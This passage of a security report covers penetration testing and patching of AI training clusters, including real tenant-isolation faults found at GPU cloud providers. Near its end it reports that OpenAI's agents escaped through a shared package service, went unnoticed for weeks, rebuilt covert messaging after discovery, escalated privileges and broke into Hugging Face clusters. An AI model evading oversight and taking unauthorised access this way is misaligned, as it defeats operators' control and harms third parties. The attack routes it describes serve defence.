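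Testers can also stop just before a step that would do damage. For example, they might show that they have permission to delete a checkpoint but leave it in place. This is weaker evidence than a completed attack, but usually strong enough to justify a fix.

The owner must decide how many staff to tell about the test. Scarfone and colleagues note that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before a test and restore the old ones afterwards. Keeping the date from administrators prevents this, but someone who knows about the test has to be able to tell the defenders that it caused an alarm before they call the police or shut down a training run.

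### Evidence and the retest

Each tester should keep a log. SP 800-115 lists the minimum contents as the date and time, the tester's name, the testing and target machines, the tool, the command and any comments. The log lets the owner distinguish the testers' actions from a real attacker's, and helps settle arguments when something breaks during the test.

The owner can also compare the testers' log with the cluster's own. If the testers tried 200 connections to the management network and the monitoring system recorded 30, it missed 170 and might miss a real intruder's attempts as well. RDMA needs a different method because the host keeps no record of each read. The testers can put a unique number in the memory they intend to read. If that number appears on the attacking machine, the read succeeded.

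Testers should record failed attacks as carefully as successful ones. A finding of "no access to the management network" may mean that they tried every address from four places, or that they tried one address and gave up.

The finished report is valuable to a thief because it describes how to reach the weights. Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting the results, keeping them apart from everyday systems and limiting who can read them. Some organisations do not let outside testers keep any data after delivering the report.

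After that, the owner looks for the cause of each fault. A host with the wrong partition membership might be the result of one engineer's mistake, or of an installation script that will repeat the mistake on every new host. Administrators may want to fix problems during the test. The guide advises them to follow their normal change procedure, which is sensible on a training cluster because a hurried network change could stop a run.

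To confirm a repair, the testers have to repeat the original attack exactly. They should then try a variation, because a fix may block one command and leave the underlying weakness. Having the responsible engineer sign a statement that the work is complete costs less, but it doesn't test the repair.

### A sample scope

Suppose a cloud provider has a cluster of 4,096 accelerators in 512 hosts. An AI developer rents 384 of the hosts and a drug company rents 112, which leaves 16 spares. Both customers rent whole hosts and have root on them, but they share the back-end network, the storage system and the provider's management staff.

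The provider and the AI developer hire four outside testers for four weeks and agree on these terms:

- **Harm:** theft of the developer's weights, or one tenant reading or changing another's data.
- **Attacker:** a criminal group that can rent machines on the same cluster.
- **Starting access:** one week each from the internet, a copied researcher account, a hostile job with root on its hosts, and a provider administrator's account limited to the test hosts.
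- **Systems included:** eight spare hosts, the jump host, the login node, the gateways to the internet, and the storage folders that hold decoy weights. Testers may send the scheduler and subnet manager any request that an ordinary tenant can send.
- **Systems excluded:** all 496 rented hosts, real checkpoints, the drug company's accounts and data, power and cooling controls, switch firmware, and services that outside companies run. The rules list each excluded system by name and address.
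- **Forbidden methods:** floods of traffic, phishing, and changes to the subnet manager.
- **Stop conditions:** a customer's job fails, the subnet manager takes more than ten seconds to respond, a tester sees a customer's data, or anyone finds signs of a real intruder. The duty officer at either company can also stop the test by phone.
- **Evidence:** logs from both sides, and a marked file or number for every successful attack.
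- **Retest:** the same team repeats each successful attack within 30 days of the repair.

The provider divides the eight test hosts between two tenants that belong to the testers, so that they can attack from one and watch for the result in the other. If they had only one tenant, they would have to break into a real customer's machines to prove that the separation between tenants had failed.

The provider should create these tenants with the process it uses for paying customers. If its best engineer sets them up by hand, a pass will show little about the two real tenants.

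The decoy weights are random numbers in the format of a real checkpoint. The developer makes the file 500 GB, the size of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, and puts a different marker in each copy. The decoy must be in the same storage system as the real weights, under the same access rules and key broker, or the test will examine protections that the real weights do not have. The only exception is that the copied researcher account cannot open real checkpoints.

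The testers then turn each zero-trust claim into something that can fail.

| Claim | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Access ends when a login expires or its owner leaves | Use one certificate a minute after it expires, and another after removing its owner from the project | The jump host and login node refuse both |
| Users cannot reach the management network | Try every management address from the login node and from a test host with root | No connection opens, and the security team gets an alert within five minutes |
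| A job's credential opens only that job's data | Use it to request a marked file that belongs to another job | The storage system refuses |
| Tenants cannot exchange back-end traffic | Send packets from the first test tenant to every host in the second, with every partition key the sender holds | No packet arrives |
| Root on a host does not give control of its DPU | Try to restart and reinstall the DPU from the host | Both attempts fail |
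| Only approved firmware gets a key | Start a test host with an old signed version and ask for the decoy's key | The key broker refuses |
| Nothing survives a change of tenant | Leave markers on the disks, in accelerator memory and on the management controller, return the host, then rent it as the second tenant | The testers find no markers |
| One administrator cannot open the weights alone | Ask for the decoy's key without a second approver | The key broker refuses and logs the request |
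| A thief cannot copy the weights out before someone notices | Send the decoy through every permitted exit at once | No more than 2.25 GB leaves before the duty officer closes the connections |

The figure in the last row, less than half a per cent of the decoy, assumes a total outbound limit of 10 megabits per second for the cluster and 30 minutes for the duty officer to respond. Everyone should agree on such numbers before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to call any result acceptable.

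A failed attack also counts as a pass only if it would have worked without the control. A packet might fail to arrive, for example, because the testers' software is broken. The testers should first send the same packet between two hosts in the same tenant, where it should arrive, and only then try it across the tenant boundary.

### How many hosts to check

The testers attack eight hosts, but the owner wants to know about all 512, so someone also has to check whether the rented hosts have the same settings as the test hosts. The provider's staff can do this with read-only commands while the testers watch.

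If checking every host is impractical, the owner can check a random sample. When a share *p* of hosts has a fault, the probability that all *n* hosts in the sample are free of it is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one faulty host is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 5 per cent of hosts have the fault, a sample of 59 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

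| Share of hosts with the fault | Hosts to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a very large cluster. In a smaller one, the same sample covers more of the total, so it is slightly more likely to include a faulty host. If 26 of the 512 hosts are faulty, checking 59 finds at least one about 96 per cent of the time.

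A single faulty host is much harder to find. In a cluster of 10,000 hosts, a random sample of 59 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it, and the owner would need to check 9,500 hosts for a 95 per cent chance. In the 512-host cluster, 59 checks give an 11.5 per cent chance. But an intruder may need only one faulty host, for example if it is a full member of the default InfiniBand partition.

A clean sample does not rule out faults in the other hosts. If 20 of the 512 hosts were faulty, about one sample in twelve would miss them all. The calculation also assumes that a check always detects the fault. If a check detects it only four times in five, a fault affecting 5 per cent of hosts needs 74 checks.

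Faults often come in groups, perhaps because one team installed a rack or one delivery had old firmware. Sampling hosts from each rack, hardware generation and tenant makes the test less likely to miss a whole group.

Sampling works best for faults that many hosts share and that take a long time to test. If one tester needs a day to try to break out of a container on one host, testing 59 hosts would take 59 of the team's 80 working days. Sampling is a poor way to look for a wrong setting, because software can check every host quickly. At ten seconds a host, a program could read the partition settings of all 512 in about 85 minutes.

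That program should not rely on what each host reports about itself, because an intruder with root access can falsify it. The program can instead get partition memberships from the subnet manager and switches, and firmware versions from signed attestation reports.

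## What tests of rented GPU clusters have found

The sample scope above is hypothetical, but testers have found several of the faults it covers on real clusters. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, tests clusters from companies that rent out accelerators and rates the companies in its ClusterMAX series. Most of these companies are neoclouds, which are cloud providers that specialise in accelerators.

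From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers extensively and did lighter checks on single machines from many others. They had the access of a customer, which resembles the hostile-job starting point because a customer can run any program. They looked only for known problems, such as software with published flaws (some more than three years old) and settings that exposed tenants to one another. They report no new flaws, so the providers could have found the same faults from public information.

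Much of this work was closer to a vulnerability scan than a penetration test, because the testers checked software versions and settings against a list. In a few cases they also showed what an intruder could do. The table lists the main cases by missing control.

| Missing control | What the testers could reach | How far they went |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted default InfiniBand partition | The names of 532 hosts and endpoints | Stopped when they saw the list |
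| An InfiniBand management key | A list of 80 nodes, of which four were theirs | Listed the nodes |
| A limit on the monitoring credential | Every tenant's logs and measurements | Ran queries and identified other customers |
| Separate hosts and networks for each tenant | Another tenant's programs | Ran code in a second tenant of their own |
| Current container software | Root on the virtual machine under the container | Did not attack the virtual machine |

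### Missing keys on the InfiniBand network

On one cluster, the provider had created a partition for the testers but left the default partition active. A query to the cluster's directory returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and some of the names revealed other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the SA_Key, which protects the directory.

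On another cluster, the testers had four hosts and could see 80 nodes. The provider had set no M_Key, the key that protects each device's configuration. The partitions were also misconfigured, and the four hosts could not reach one another over InfiniBand.

Nanos and colleagues attribute both the visible neighbours and the broken connection to the partition settings, but the causes may be separate. Discovery programs generally send management packets, which partition keys do not block, so the missing M_Key may be enough to explain why the 80 nodes were visible. They describe the four hosts as full members of two partitions, with the keys 0x7001 and 0x7fff. If those are the complete keys, the top bit of each is 0 and the hosts were only limited members of both, which would explain the broken connection. If the causes are separate, correcting the partitions would restore the tenant's own traffic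 but could still leave the neighbours visible.

The provider replied that it had not finished commissioning the cluster and had left out the M_Key in the rush to hand over the machines. This is a fair explanation for a test cluster, but the same omission could happen with paying customers, who are often in a hurry too.

On the same cluster, the provider's own SSH key gave root access to every host without a password, so anyone who stole that key would control them all. InfiniBand keys would not fix this weakness. The hosts also had no active firewall.

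### One credential for every tenant's logs

Another provider gave its customers a monitoring dashboard built with Grafana, a program that draws charts from stored measurements. The testers' dashboard showed their own four hosts and one machine that belonged to somebody else. They reported the mistake, looked further, and found that the dashboard fetched its data from a shared database using a credential that could read every tenant's records, so customers' data was separated only in the display.

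The testers used this credential to send their own queries to the database. They found records from AI research institutions, banks, telecoms companies and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing. The records showed how busy each customer's accelerators were (many were idle), how full each directory was, and the names of projects and running programs. They also included measurements from the firewalls and switches. If a customer was renting out the machines to others, the records identified those renters too.

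Nanos and colleagues don't report finding model weights in these records. But a competitor could still have used the records to work out when a large training run began and how many machines it used, and an intruder could have used the network details to plan an attack.

In zero-trust terms, the provider had put its policy enforcement point in the dashboard, where anyone with the credential could bypass it. The database itself should have rejected requests for other tenants' records, and each tenant should have had a separate credential. The provider fixed the fault within a week, and the testers confirmed the repair.

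Under the sample rules of engagement in the previous section, this test would have stopped as soon as a tester saw another customer's data. By going further, the testers got stronger evidence of the harm, but they also read records whose owners had probably not consented.

### How small faults let one tenant run code in another

The most serious case involved vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant a virtual Kubernetes control plane. The provider ran it in a mode that keeps tenants' programs on shared hosts. The software's maker advises against this mode for customers who need strong separation. In its reply to the article, *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), the company confirmed that the provider had ignored this advice.

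From inside their own tenant, the testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical machines. This first, minor finding suggested that customers were sharing hosts. The testers then found that all the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the program that manages accelerator drivers for every tenant. The cluster did not enforce its default-deny rules correctly, and the kubelet on each host (the agent that starts containers) had a public internet address.

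Together these faults gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in that tenant's environment. They built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. The provider set up a second tenant for them to attack, so the demonstration did not affect any real customers.

One real customer on the cluster sold access to open AI models. Nanos and colleagues warn that an intruder could have read the prompts of that customer's users and altered the answers. If a user's AI agent automatically ran commands it received from a model, it might then have run the intruder's commands on the user's computer. The testers did not carry out this last step, but it follows from the access they demonstrated.

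Nanos and colleagues do not describe the three routes in detail, so the last two columns of this table are inferences.

| Fault | What it probably gave an intruder | Would repairing it alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants shared hosts | A neighbour's programs and credentials, after gaining root | No, if an intruder could still use another host's kubelet |
| Software was over two years old | Known ways to escape from a container | Only until someone found another flaw |
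| Default-deny rules did not work | Connections to another tenant's pods | No, because these rules do not protect the host's own services |
| Kubelets had public addresses | A connection to the agent that starts containers | No, because an intruder could still escape from a container on a shared host |

The best change would have been to give each tenant dedicated hosts and a private network. An intruder who escaped from a container would then have found only their own programs on the host, and could not have connected to another tenant's kubelet. vCluster recommends this design and warns that dedicated hosts also need separate networks. A provider can set up both when it prepares a machine for a customer.

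The provider could also have configured each kubelet to require a valid certificate, which would have protected it even on a public address. This is good zero-trust practice, but it would not have stopped an intruder who already had root on a shared host.

The weakness of shared hosts was well known by then. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, once separated customers by namespace on a shared Kubernetes cluster. The first ClusterMAX report criticised that design in March 2025. According to vCluster, CoreWeave needed a large team and several years to build its own replacement. A provider that starts with shared hosts can therefore face an expensive change once it has customers on them.

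### Container escapes that stopped at a virtual machine

On several other clusters, the testers escaped from a container through the flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit described earlier. They gained root, but only on a virtual machine, and they did not try to break out of it.

The chained attack and these escapes both began with outdated software, but in the escapes a virtual machine still separated the intruder from the host. Nobody attacked the virtual machine, so these tests show the value of a second barrier but not how strong this one was.

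NVIDIA had already fixed the flaw when SemiAnalysis used it successfully against more than a dozen providers in its 2025 tests. The attack worked again in 2026, so some providers were still running the old toolkit months later.

Version checks found problems at well-known companies too. Microsoft's Azure passed the checks on container software in its Kubernetes environment, but its NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum in both environments the testers examined. An unnamed, lower-rated provider failed all four checks in the comparison by Nanos and colleagues. Its version of Docker, a program that runs containers, had a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host.

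An old version number is weaker evidence than a successful escape, because the provider may have blocked the flaw in another way or may not use the faulty feature.

### How the providers responded

Nanos and colleagues say they told every provider what they had found and how to fix it. For each fault, they either checked the repair themselves or relied on the provider's written confirmation. No provider missed the 90-day deadline they set.

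The provider in the vCluster case needed several reminders over a few months. Nanos and colleagues say it fixed the problem mainly by upgrading the software and following its maker's recommendations. vCluster says it helped the provider move to a more resilient design before the article appeared. Neither says plainly that the tenants no longer share hosts. That matters because tenants on shared hosts would still be exposed to the next container escape, even with a newer version of the software.

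When some providers responded slowly or with hostility, the testers told those providers' customers, prospective customers and investors about the faults. This put considerable pressure on the companies, and Nanos and colleagues believe it worked out well for everyone.

One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about visible InfiniBand endpoints. The team said the wording could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the test date from December to November. The exchange was about 2025 tests, so some of the InfiniBand evidence in the August 2026 article may be older than the April-to-July round of tests.

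Responses also varied in the 2025 round. SemiAnalysis reported that Fluidstack patched a flaw less than an hour after the testers notified it. It also reported that GMO handed over a new cluster with outdated container software, although the company's own scanners had already flagged the software and it had planned an update.

Outside researchers have little financial reason to look for these faults. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for reports of security flaws. The others offer at most a contact address, while Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious reports about their clouds.

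### How far the results apply

The 25 providers tested extensively were not a random sample. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers and counted 323 in the market, so the 25 are about a third of those reviewed and 8 per cent of those counted.

The providers gave SemiAnalysis the clusters it tested and knew they would be publicly rated, which could bias the results in either direction. A provider might prepare a test cluster more carefully than usual, or rush out an unfinished one, as happened with the missing M_Key.

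The article also describes how common each fault was with words such as "multiple" and "a handful" instead of rates. It does not give the number of the 32 clusters that used InfiniBand, shared hosts or containers without virtual machines. Two faulty InfiniBand networks out of 20 would be very different from two out of three. The findings show that these faults occur on commercial clusters, but they do not support the article's headline claim that most neoclouds have poor security.

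ClusterMAX rates managed clusters, where the provider installs and runs much of the software. Frontier AI companies usually rent whole machines, so faults in a provider's Kubernetes service may matter less to them. But an exposed InfiniBand network or management controller could affect them as much as it would customers of managed clusters.

The testers sent the details to the providers, who can use them to check the findings. The article does not name the providers in its main cases, so other readers mostly cannot check them, and a customer may be renting from one of those providers without knowing it.

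SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells market data about these companies. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) argues that SemiAnalysis's ratings have practical value. It estimates that large training jobs cost 5 to 15 per cent less in total at a gold-rated provider than at a silver-rated one when the accelerators cost the same. Providers use the ratings in their marketing. CoreWeave, for example, advertises itself as the only company to receive the top rating three times.

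vCluster's reply is useful confirmation because the company was admitting that a customer had run its software unsafely. But the company is not a neutral witness either. The ClusterMAX criteria recommend one of its features by name, and vCluster tells providers that building on its software will help their rating.

The individual findings are still plausible, because the testers describe specific faults with known causes, and one provider's software supplier has confirmed the worst case. The broader comparison between providers calls for more caution.

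### Other evidence about providers

The 2025 round found similar InfiniBand faults. SemiAnalysis reported that at many providers, testers with a supposedly isolated cluster of two or four hosts could see far more endpoints than their own 16 or 32. The same firm did both rounds, so the 2025 results show that the problem persisted but don't independently confirm it.

The academic attacks on RDMA from 2021 and 2022 complement these tests because they assumed an attacker who could already reach the victim's connections, and SemiAnalysis found clusters where a tenant could at least see other customers' machines. Neither group carried out the whole attack, from renting a cluster in the ordinary way to accessing another customer's memory. The academic results are also several years old, so a tester would need to repeat them on current network cards before relying on them.

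Omdia (2026), a market research company, studied 50 neoclouds and found that 43 per cent were looking for network engineers and security specialists. More than a third had contracts that minimised their liability. Omdia did not try to break in to any of them, and a growing company may advertise for specialists even if it already employs good ones. Still, a shortage of skilled staff would help explain why providers leave important keys unset.

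Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, has also criticized neoclouds' security. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*, he said that only one neocloud he had looked at separated tenants well enough to consider for his customers' work, and that some leading neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of how to do so. As a buyer, Wendell has reason to look closely, but he did not publish a test, and Databricks has chosen the neocloud Nebius as a supplier.

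The providers' own accounts mostly describe their controls. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) says each of its large clusters has a single tenant and shares no components from the perimeter firewall down. If that is accurate, the cross-tenant attacks above could not happen there in the same form, because no other tenant would be inside the firewall. Lambda also reports completing a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such an audit may give customers some confidence, but it does not show what happened when someone attacked the cluster. SemiAnalysis treats this kind of audit as the minimum acceptable standard.

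Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* summarises what two other neoclouds say about their security. CoreWeave lists access management, encryption and network controls, and Nebius cites stronger controls and a partnership with the security company CrowdStrike. These are company claims rather than test results, though a penetration test could check them.

### Leading developers' own clusters

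Much less is public about tests of leading AI developers' own training clusters. Anyone with enough money can rent hosts from a neocloud and see what a customer can reach, but an outsider needs an invitation to test a developer's internal cluster. The developer also has good reason to keep the results secret.

Developers' published reports, such as Anthropic's on its ASL-3 protections, tend to describe controls rather than test results. Customers cannot expect much help from disclosure rules. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* finds the current system for disclosing cloud flaws inadequate for AI and says that providers operate without public accountability.

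The escape of OpenAI's agents through a shared package service in 2026 provides some evidence of the kind that normally stays private after a planned test. Nanos and colleagues, drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, report that the first attack was on 8 May and that the agents reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI discovered the activity on 4 July, after the agents had used the package service so heavily that it broke.

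The agents' first intrusion, which was not a red-team exercise, went unnoticed for 57 days, and they had internet access for 39 of them. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted training. Within four days of the discovery, the agents had set up a new way to exchange messages, and they later gained higher privileges. OpenAI detected this second intrusion on 19 July.

By then the agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to several of its Kubernetes clusters. The affected cluster had no admission policy to reject containers configured to run with special privileges on the host. Kubernetes operators can add such a policy without buying new hardware.

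These attacks were real, so they avoid one weakness of planned tests, where the defenders may know the date. But nobody chose the targets to answer a particular question. The agents attacked a research environment and another company's servers, so the episode is little evidence of how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

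## Testing and patching while training continues

SemiAnalysis ran its tests on machines that providers had lent it, so it had no training run of its own at risk, whereas an AI developer usually does. A common objection to penetration testing is that it is too disruptive for a cluster in use, and owners delay security patches for the same reason. The objection is stronger for tests that could damage a checkpoint store than for tests that could only crash a host, which would do far less harm.

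### What an interruption costs

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning the accelerators take each step together, so one failed host leaves the rest waiting at the all-reduce. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how all the hosts at Meta then restart from the last checkpoint. They also have to rebuild their connections, because the usual communication software needs a complete list of members when it starts.

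Checkpoints limit the loss to the work done since the last save. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions 30 minutes as a typical interval, so an interruption loses 15 minutes of work on average. Recovery often took more than ten minutes on 10,000 accelerators.

Suppose a run on 16,384 accelerators, at $2 an hour each, loses 15 minutes of work and needs another 15 minutes to restart. The interruption costs 16,384 × $2 × 0.5 hours, or about $16,400, compared with about $786,000 a day for the run.

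Meta used the same number of accelerators to train Llama 3 in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90 per cent of the time training. The average interruption must therefore have stopped training for less than 19 minutes, so the half hour in the example is somewhat pessimistic. One extra crash caused by a tester would have raised the number of interruptions by about a quarter of one per cent.

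Newer figures show how much depends on the size of the run and the way it recovers:

| Run | Accelerators | Interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | One every 3 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | Not given | Up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Meta, all hosts restart | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes (estimate) | 44% |
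| Meta, only the affected group restarts | About 98,000 | One every 18 minutes (estimate) | 80% |

Meta's 32,000-accelerator job ran on servers with eight accelerators each and was interrupted about nine times a day. At the same rate per server, a 100,000-accelerator job would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute estimate implies that each server causes more interruptions in the larger job.

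At that scale, full restarts take up to ten of every 18 minutes. Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand accelerators, each with its own copy of the model. When a host fails, its group restarts while the others continue training, which reduces the delay to three minutes. The same design would reduce the training time lost to a tester's mistake.

Operators also stop runs on purpose. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions to the 32,000-accelerator job, 42 of them caused by host maintenance. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data, about a sixth of all incidents on its training platform. Operators who accept these stops have little reason to refuse a test that is likely, at worst, to crash one host.

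### Damage that is harder to undo

Some accidents are much worse, either because they affect every host or because nobody notices them. The table uses the same 16,384 accelerators, and the durations are illustrative.

| Accident during a test | Time lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One host crashes | 30 minutes | $16,400 |
| The back-end network fails for four hours | 4.5 hours, including lost work and the restart | $147,000 |
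| An altered model goes unnoticed for five days | 5 days | $3.9 million |
| Someone deletes the last week's checkpoints, and the run then crashes | 7 days | $5.5 million |

A scheduler failure may do no harm at first, because jobs that are already running can often continue without it. But if hardware then fails, which may happen within hours on a cluster this size, the run can't restart until someone repairs the scheduler.

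Shared systems also fail when no one is testing them. In three months ByteDance recorded 1,599 InfiniBand errors, 1,176 failures to connect to a file system and 1,104 errors in a shared storage service. Wan and colleagues relied less on shared storage by keeping copies of each checkpoint in the memory and on the disks of other hosts in the job. This let them save after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9 per cent. The copies would also help if a test damaged the storage system, though an accident that took down the whole cluster could destroy the copies in memory.

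A network fault may slow a training run without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that such faults last 72 minutes on average when congestion causes them. The operator should therefore watch training speed for some time after a network test, since the testers may have finished before anyone connects the slowdown with their work.

Unnoticed corruption is the hardest to deal with. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven hosts, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault had affected 32 adjacent weights out of two trillion in the model. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). If a tester accidentally changed a real model, engineers might spend days looking for a faulty chip.

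Meta looks for such chips by repeating the same short training job on single hosts and comparing the resulting checkpoints, which should be identical. The comparison can find faulty hardware, but it would not reveal altered training data, because every run would use the same altered copy.

It is therefore reasonable to object to tests that could write to shared storage, reconfigure the network or touch a real model, but an owner can run those tests somewhere else.

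### Where to run each test

| Environment | What a test can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production, with jobs running | Excess permissions, forgotten accounts, wrong settings on individual hosts, whether staff notice an intruder | The effects of a destructive attack, because testers have to avoid causing damage |
| Reserved hosts in the production cluster | Whether the shared scheduler, storage and network keep tenants apart | Faults on hosts outside the reserved part |
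| A small replica | The effects of altered firmware, a failed subnet manager or a corrupted checkpoint | Real permissions, one-off mistakes, problems that appear only at scale |
| Production during maintenance | Faults in switches and management systems, and whether the full cluster recovers | Credentials and data that exist only while a job runs, and the normal response to alarms |

Testing in production gives the most realistic results, but Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that a large network scan, a routine first step, can degrade important services much as a deliberate attack would. On a production training cluster, testers could limit themselves to scanning slowly, reading settings, and sending requests that the cluster should refuse.

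Operators can run more disruptive tests on reserved hosts. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of training jobs, each on hundreds of accelerators, to see whether a diagnostic tool could find the faulty server. It did so in 97.8 per cent of cases. Although this tested reliability rather than security, it shows that a large operator can deliberately cause failures in jobs it has set aside. The reserved hosts still share switches and storage with real jobs, so they are unsuitable for testing switch failures.

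Destructive tests are safest on a replica, but replicas are small, and some problems may appear only at full scale. Wan and colleagues found that small tests missed some errors in training code. At Meta, setting up connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A subnet manager that responds immediately on an eight-host replica might be much slower on a full cluster, and a slow manager could lead devices to stop enforcing their management keys.

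A replica also starts with clean accounts and freshly installed software. Many of the faults on rented clusters came from old software or one engineer's mistake, so a careful copy of the design would not reproduce them.

Maintenance periods are useful for tests that need the whole cluster with no job running. These periods are short, and staff may have switched off alarms or relaxed firewall rules to do their work. Testers should record which settings were temporary and check them again once training resumes.

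### Patching without stopping for long

A patch for one component often requires changes to others. Part of the accelerator driver runs in the operating system's kernel, so a kernel patch can require a new driver. Training libraries need a minimum driver version, and the firmware on accelerators and network cards has to be compatible with both. On hosts that use attestation, the operator also has to approve the new measurements.

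Engineers have reason to test firmware before they install it everywhere. A firmware bug at Meta switched some drives to read-only mode and interrupted training.

In a rolling update, the operator patches a few hosts at a time. Suppose a run uses 2,048 hosts and the cluster has 64 spares. Staff patch and test the spares, swap them into the job at its next interruption, and then patch the 64 hosts they replaced. Replacing all 2,048 hosts takes 32 swaps, or four days if the job is interrupted every three hours. The swaps add little idle time because the job has to restart after each interruption anyway.

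Operators can patch hosts in stages only if patched and unpatched hosts can run the same job together. Otherwise, they have to stop the run and patch every host at once. In the earlier example, stopping for an hour costs about $33,000, which is acceptable for a serious flaw. The larger risk is that the new software fails on all 2,048 hosts, so operators should try it on the spares first.

According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance applies urgent fixes to its training software immediately and holds other updates until the next restart after a failure, or for 24 hours by default if no failure occurs. A similar rule would suit many security patches, but an operator should treat a flaw that attackers are already exploiting as urgent.

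Advance notice of a flaw gives the operator more time to test the patch. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers join an NVIDIA programme that tells members about flaws before NVIDIA publishes them, if members keep the details secret. They add that secrecy may matter less if many people can find the same flaw with the same AI model. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, regards private lists for flaws found this way as a waste of time. Early notice still has some value on a training cluster, because testing a patch and finding a time to install it can take longer than writing it.

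Only a few of the providers that Nanos and colleagues tested had automated systems to follow suppliers' security bulletins. The others mostly patched monthly or less often. Suppose suppliers publish flaws at random times, each with a fix, and attackers can exploit each one five days later. With a 30-day patching cycle, about 83% of flaws would still be unpatched when the attacks began, compared with about 29% for a weekly cycle.

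Nanos and colleagues argue that AI models skilled at finding flaws have made monthly patching inadequate. Their statistics only partly support this. They found no clear rise in the number of published flaws in five programs they use in their tests, including Kubernetes and NVIDIA's driver. Published flaws did increase for companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find software flaws, and in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, though heavier use of the NVIDIA and AMD software could also explain its increase. The case for faster patching is strong even without a general rise, because some providers were running software with flaws that had been public for years.

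### Why a test report goes out of date

A penetration-test report describes the cluster as it was during the test. Guo and Tomlinson likewise criticize traditional audits for relying on snapshots while AI systems change continuously.

The servers in a cluster can change during training. On Meta's 32,000-accelerator job, hardware failures interrupted training about 1.8 times a day for every 1,000 servers. If the operator replaced one server each time, about 160 of every 1,000 would be different after 90 days. The real number is probably lower, because some servers fail repeatedly and others need only a reboot. Each replacement may arrive with old firmware or the wrong partition membership.

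Software changes quickly during training. Wan and colleagues show that one training job on 1,000 accelerators started 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept changing the code. Permissions change too, as people join projects and administrators make temporary exceptions that nobody removes.

The owner can turn each confirmed finding into an automatic check and repeat it whenever a host joins a job. ByteDance's spare machines already test their own health before they enter a run, and they could conveniently also check the firmware version, partition membership and DPU mode then. Such checks catch known faults that return, but they can't find a new attack route through the cluster.

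A single team of testers also misses many flaws. In the study by Lin and colleagues, ten professionals found 49 different flaws in a university network, but none of them found more than 13. Most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. It therefore makes sense to change testers each year and to search for flaws in other ways between tests.

### AI agents as testers between human engagements

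AI agents could do some of this searching. Lin and colleagues compared agents with ten professional testers on the university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 hosts. Each professional had up to ten hours of active testing. The agents included ARTEMIS, which the researchers built. It uses one language model to direct others that follow separate leads at the same time, and another component to check their findings before submission. The score for each flaw combined its severity with how difficult it was to find and exploit.

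| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | About $60 (US average) |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | Not given |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | About $60 (US average) |

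The version of ARTEMIS that came second overall cost almost as much per hour as a human tester. The $18-an-hour version came seventh out of 15, and nearly half its findings were wrong. The agents' costs include only the use of the models, not the time of the researcher who watched every run or the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network.

ARTEMIS could investigate several hosts at once, while one human tester noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. ARTEMIS had trouble with programs with graphical interfaces, and it mistook some failed logins for successful ones. When the researchers gave it hints, it found four flaws it had missed, so its main weakness seemed to be working out where to look.

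The study was small, and the IT staff approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. It also took place on a general university network, so it doesn't show whether an agent can find faults in InfiniBand partitions or attestation.

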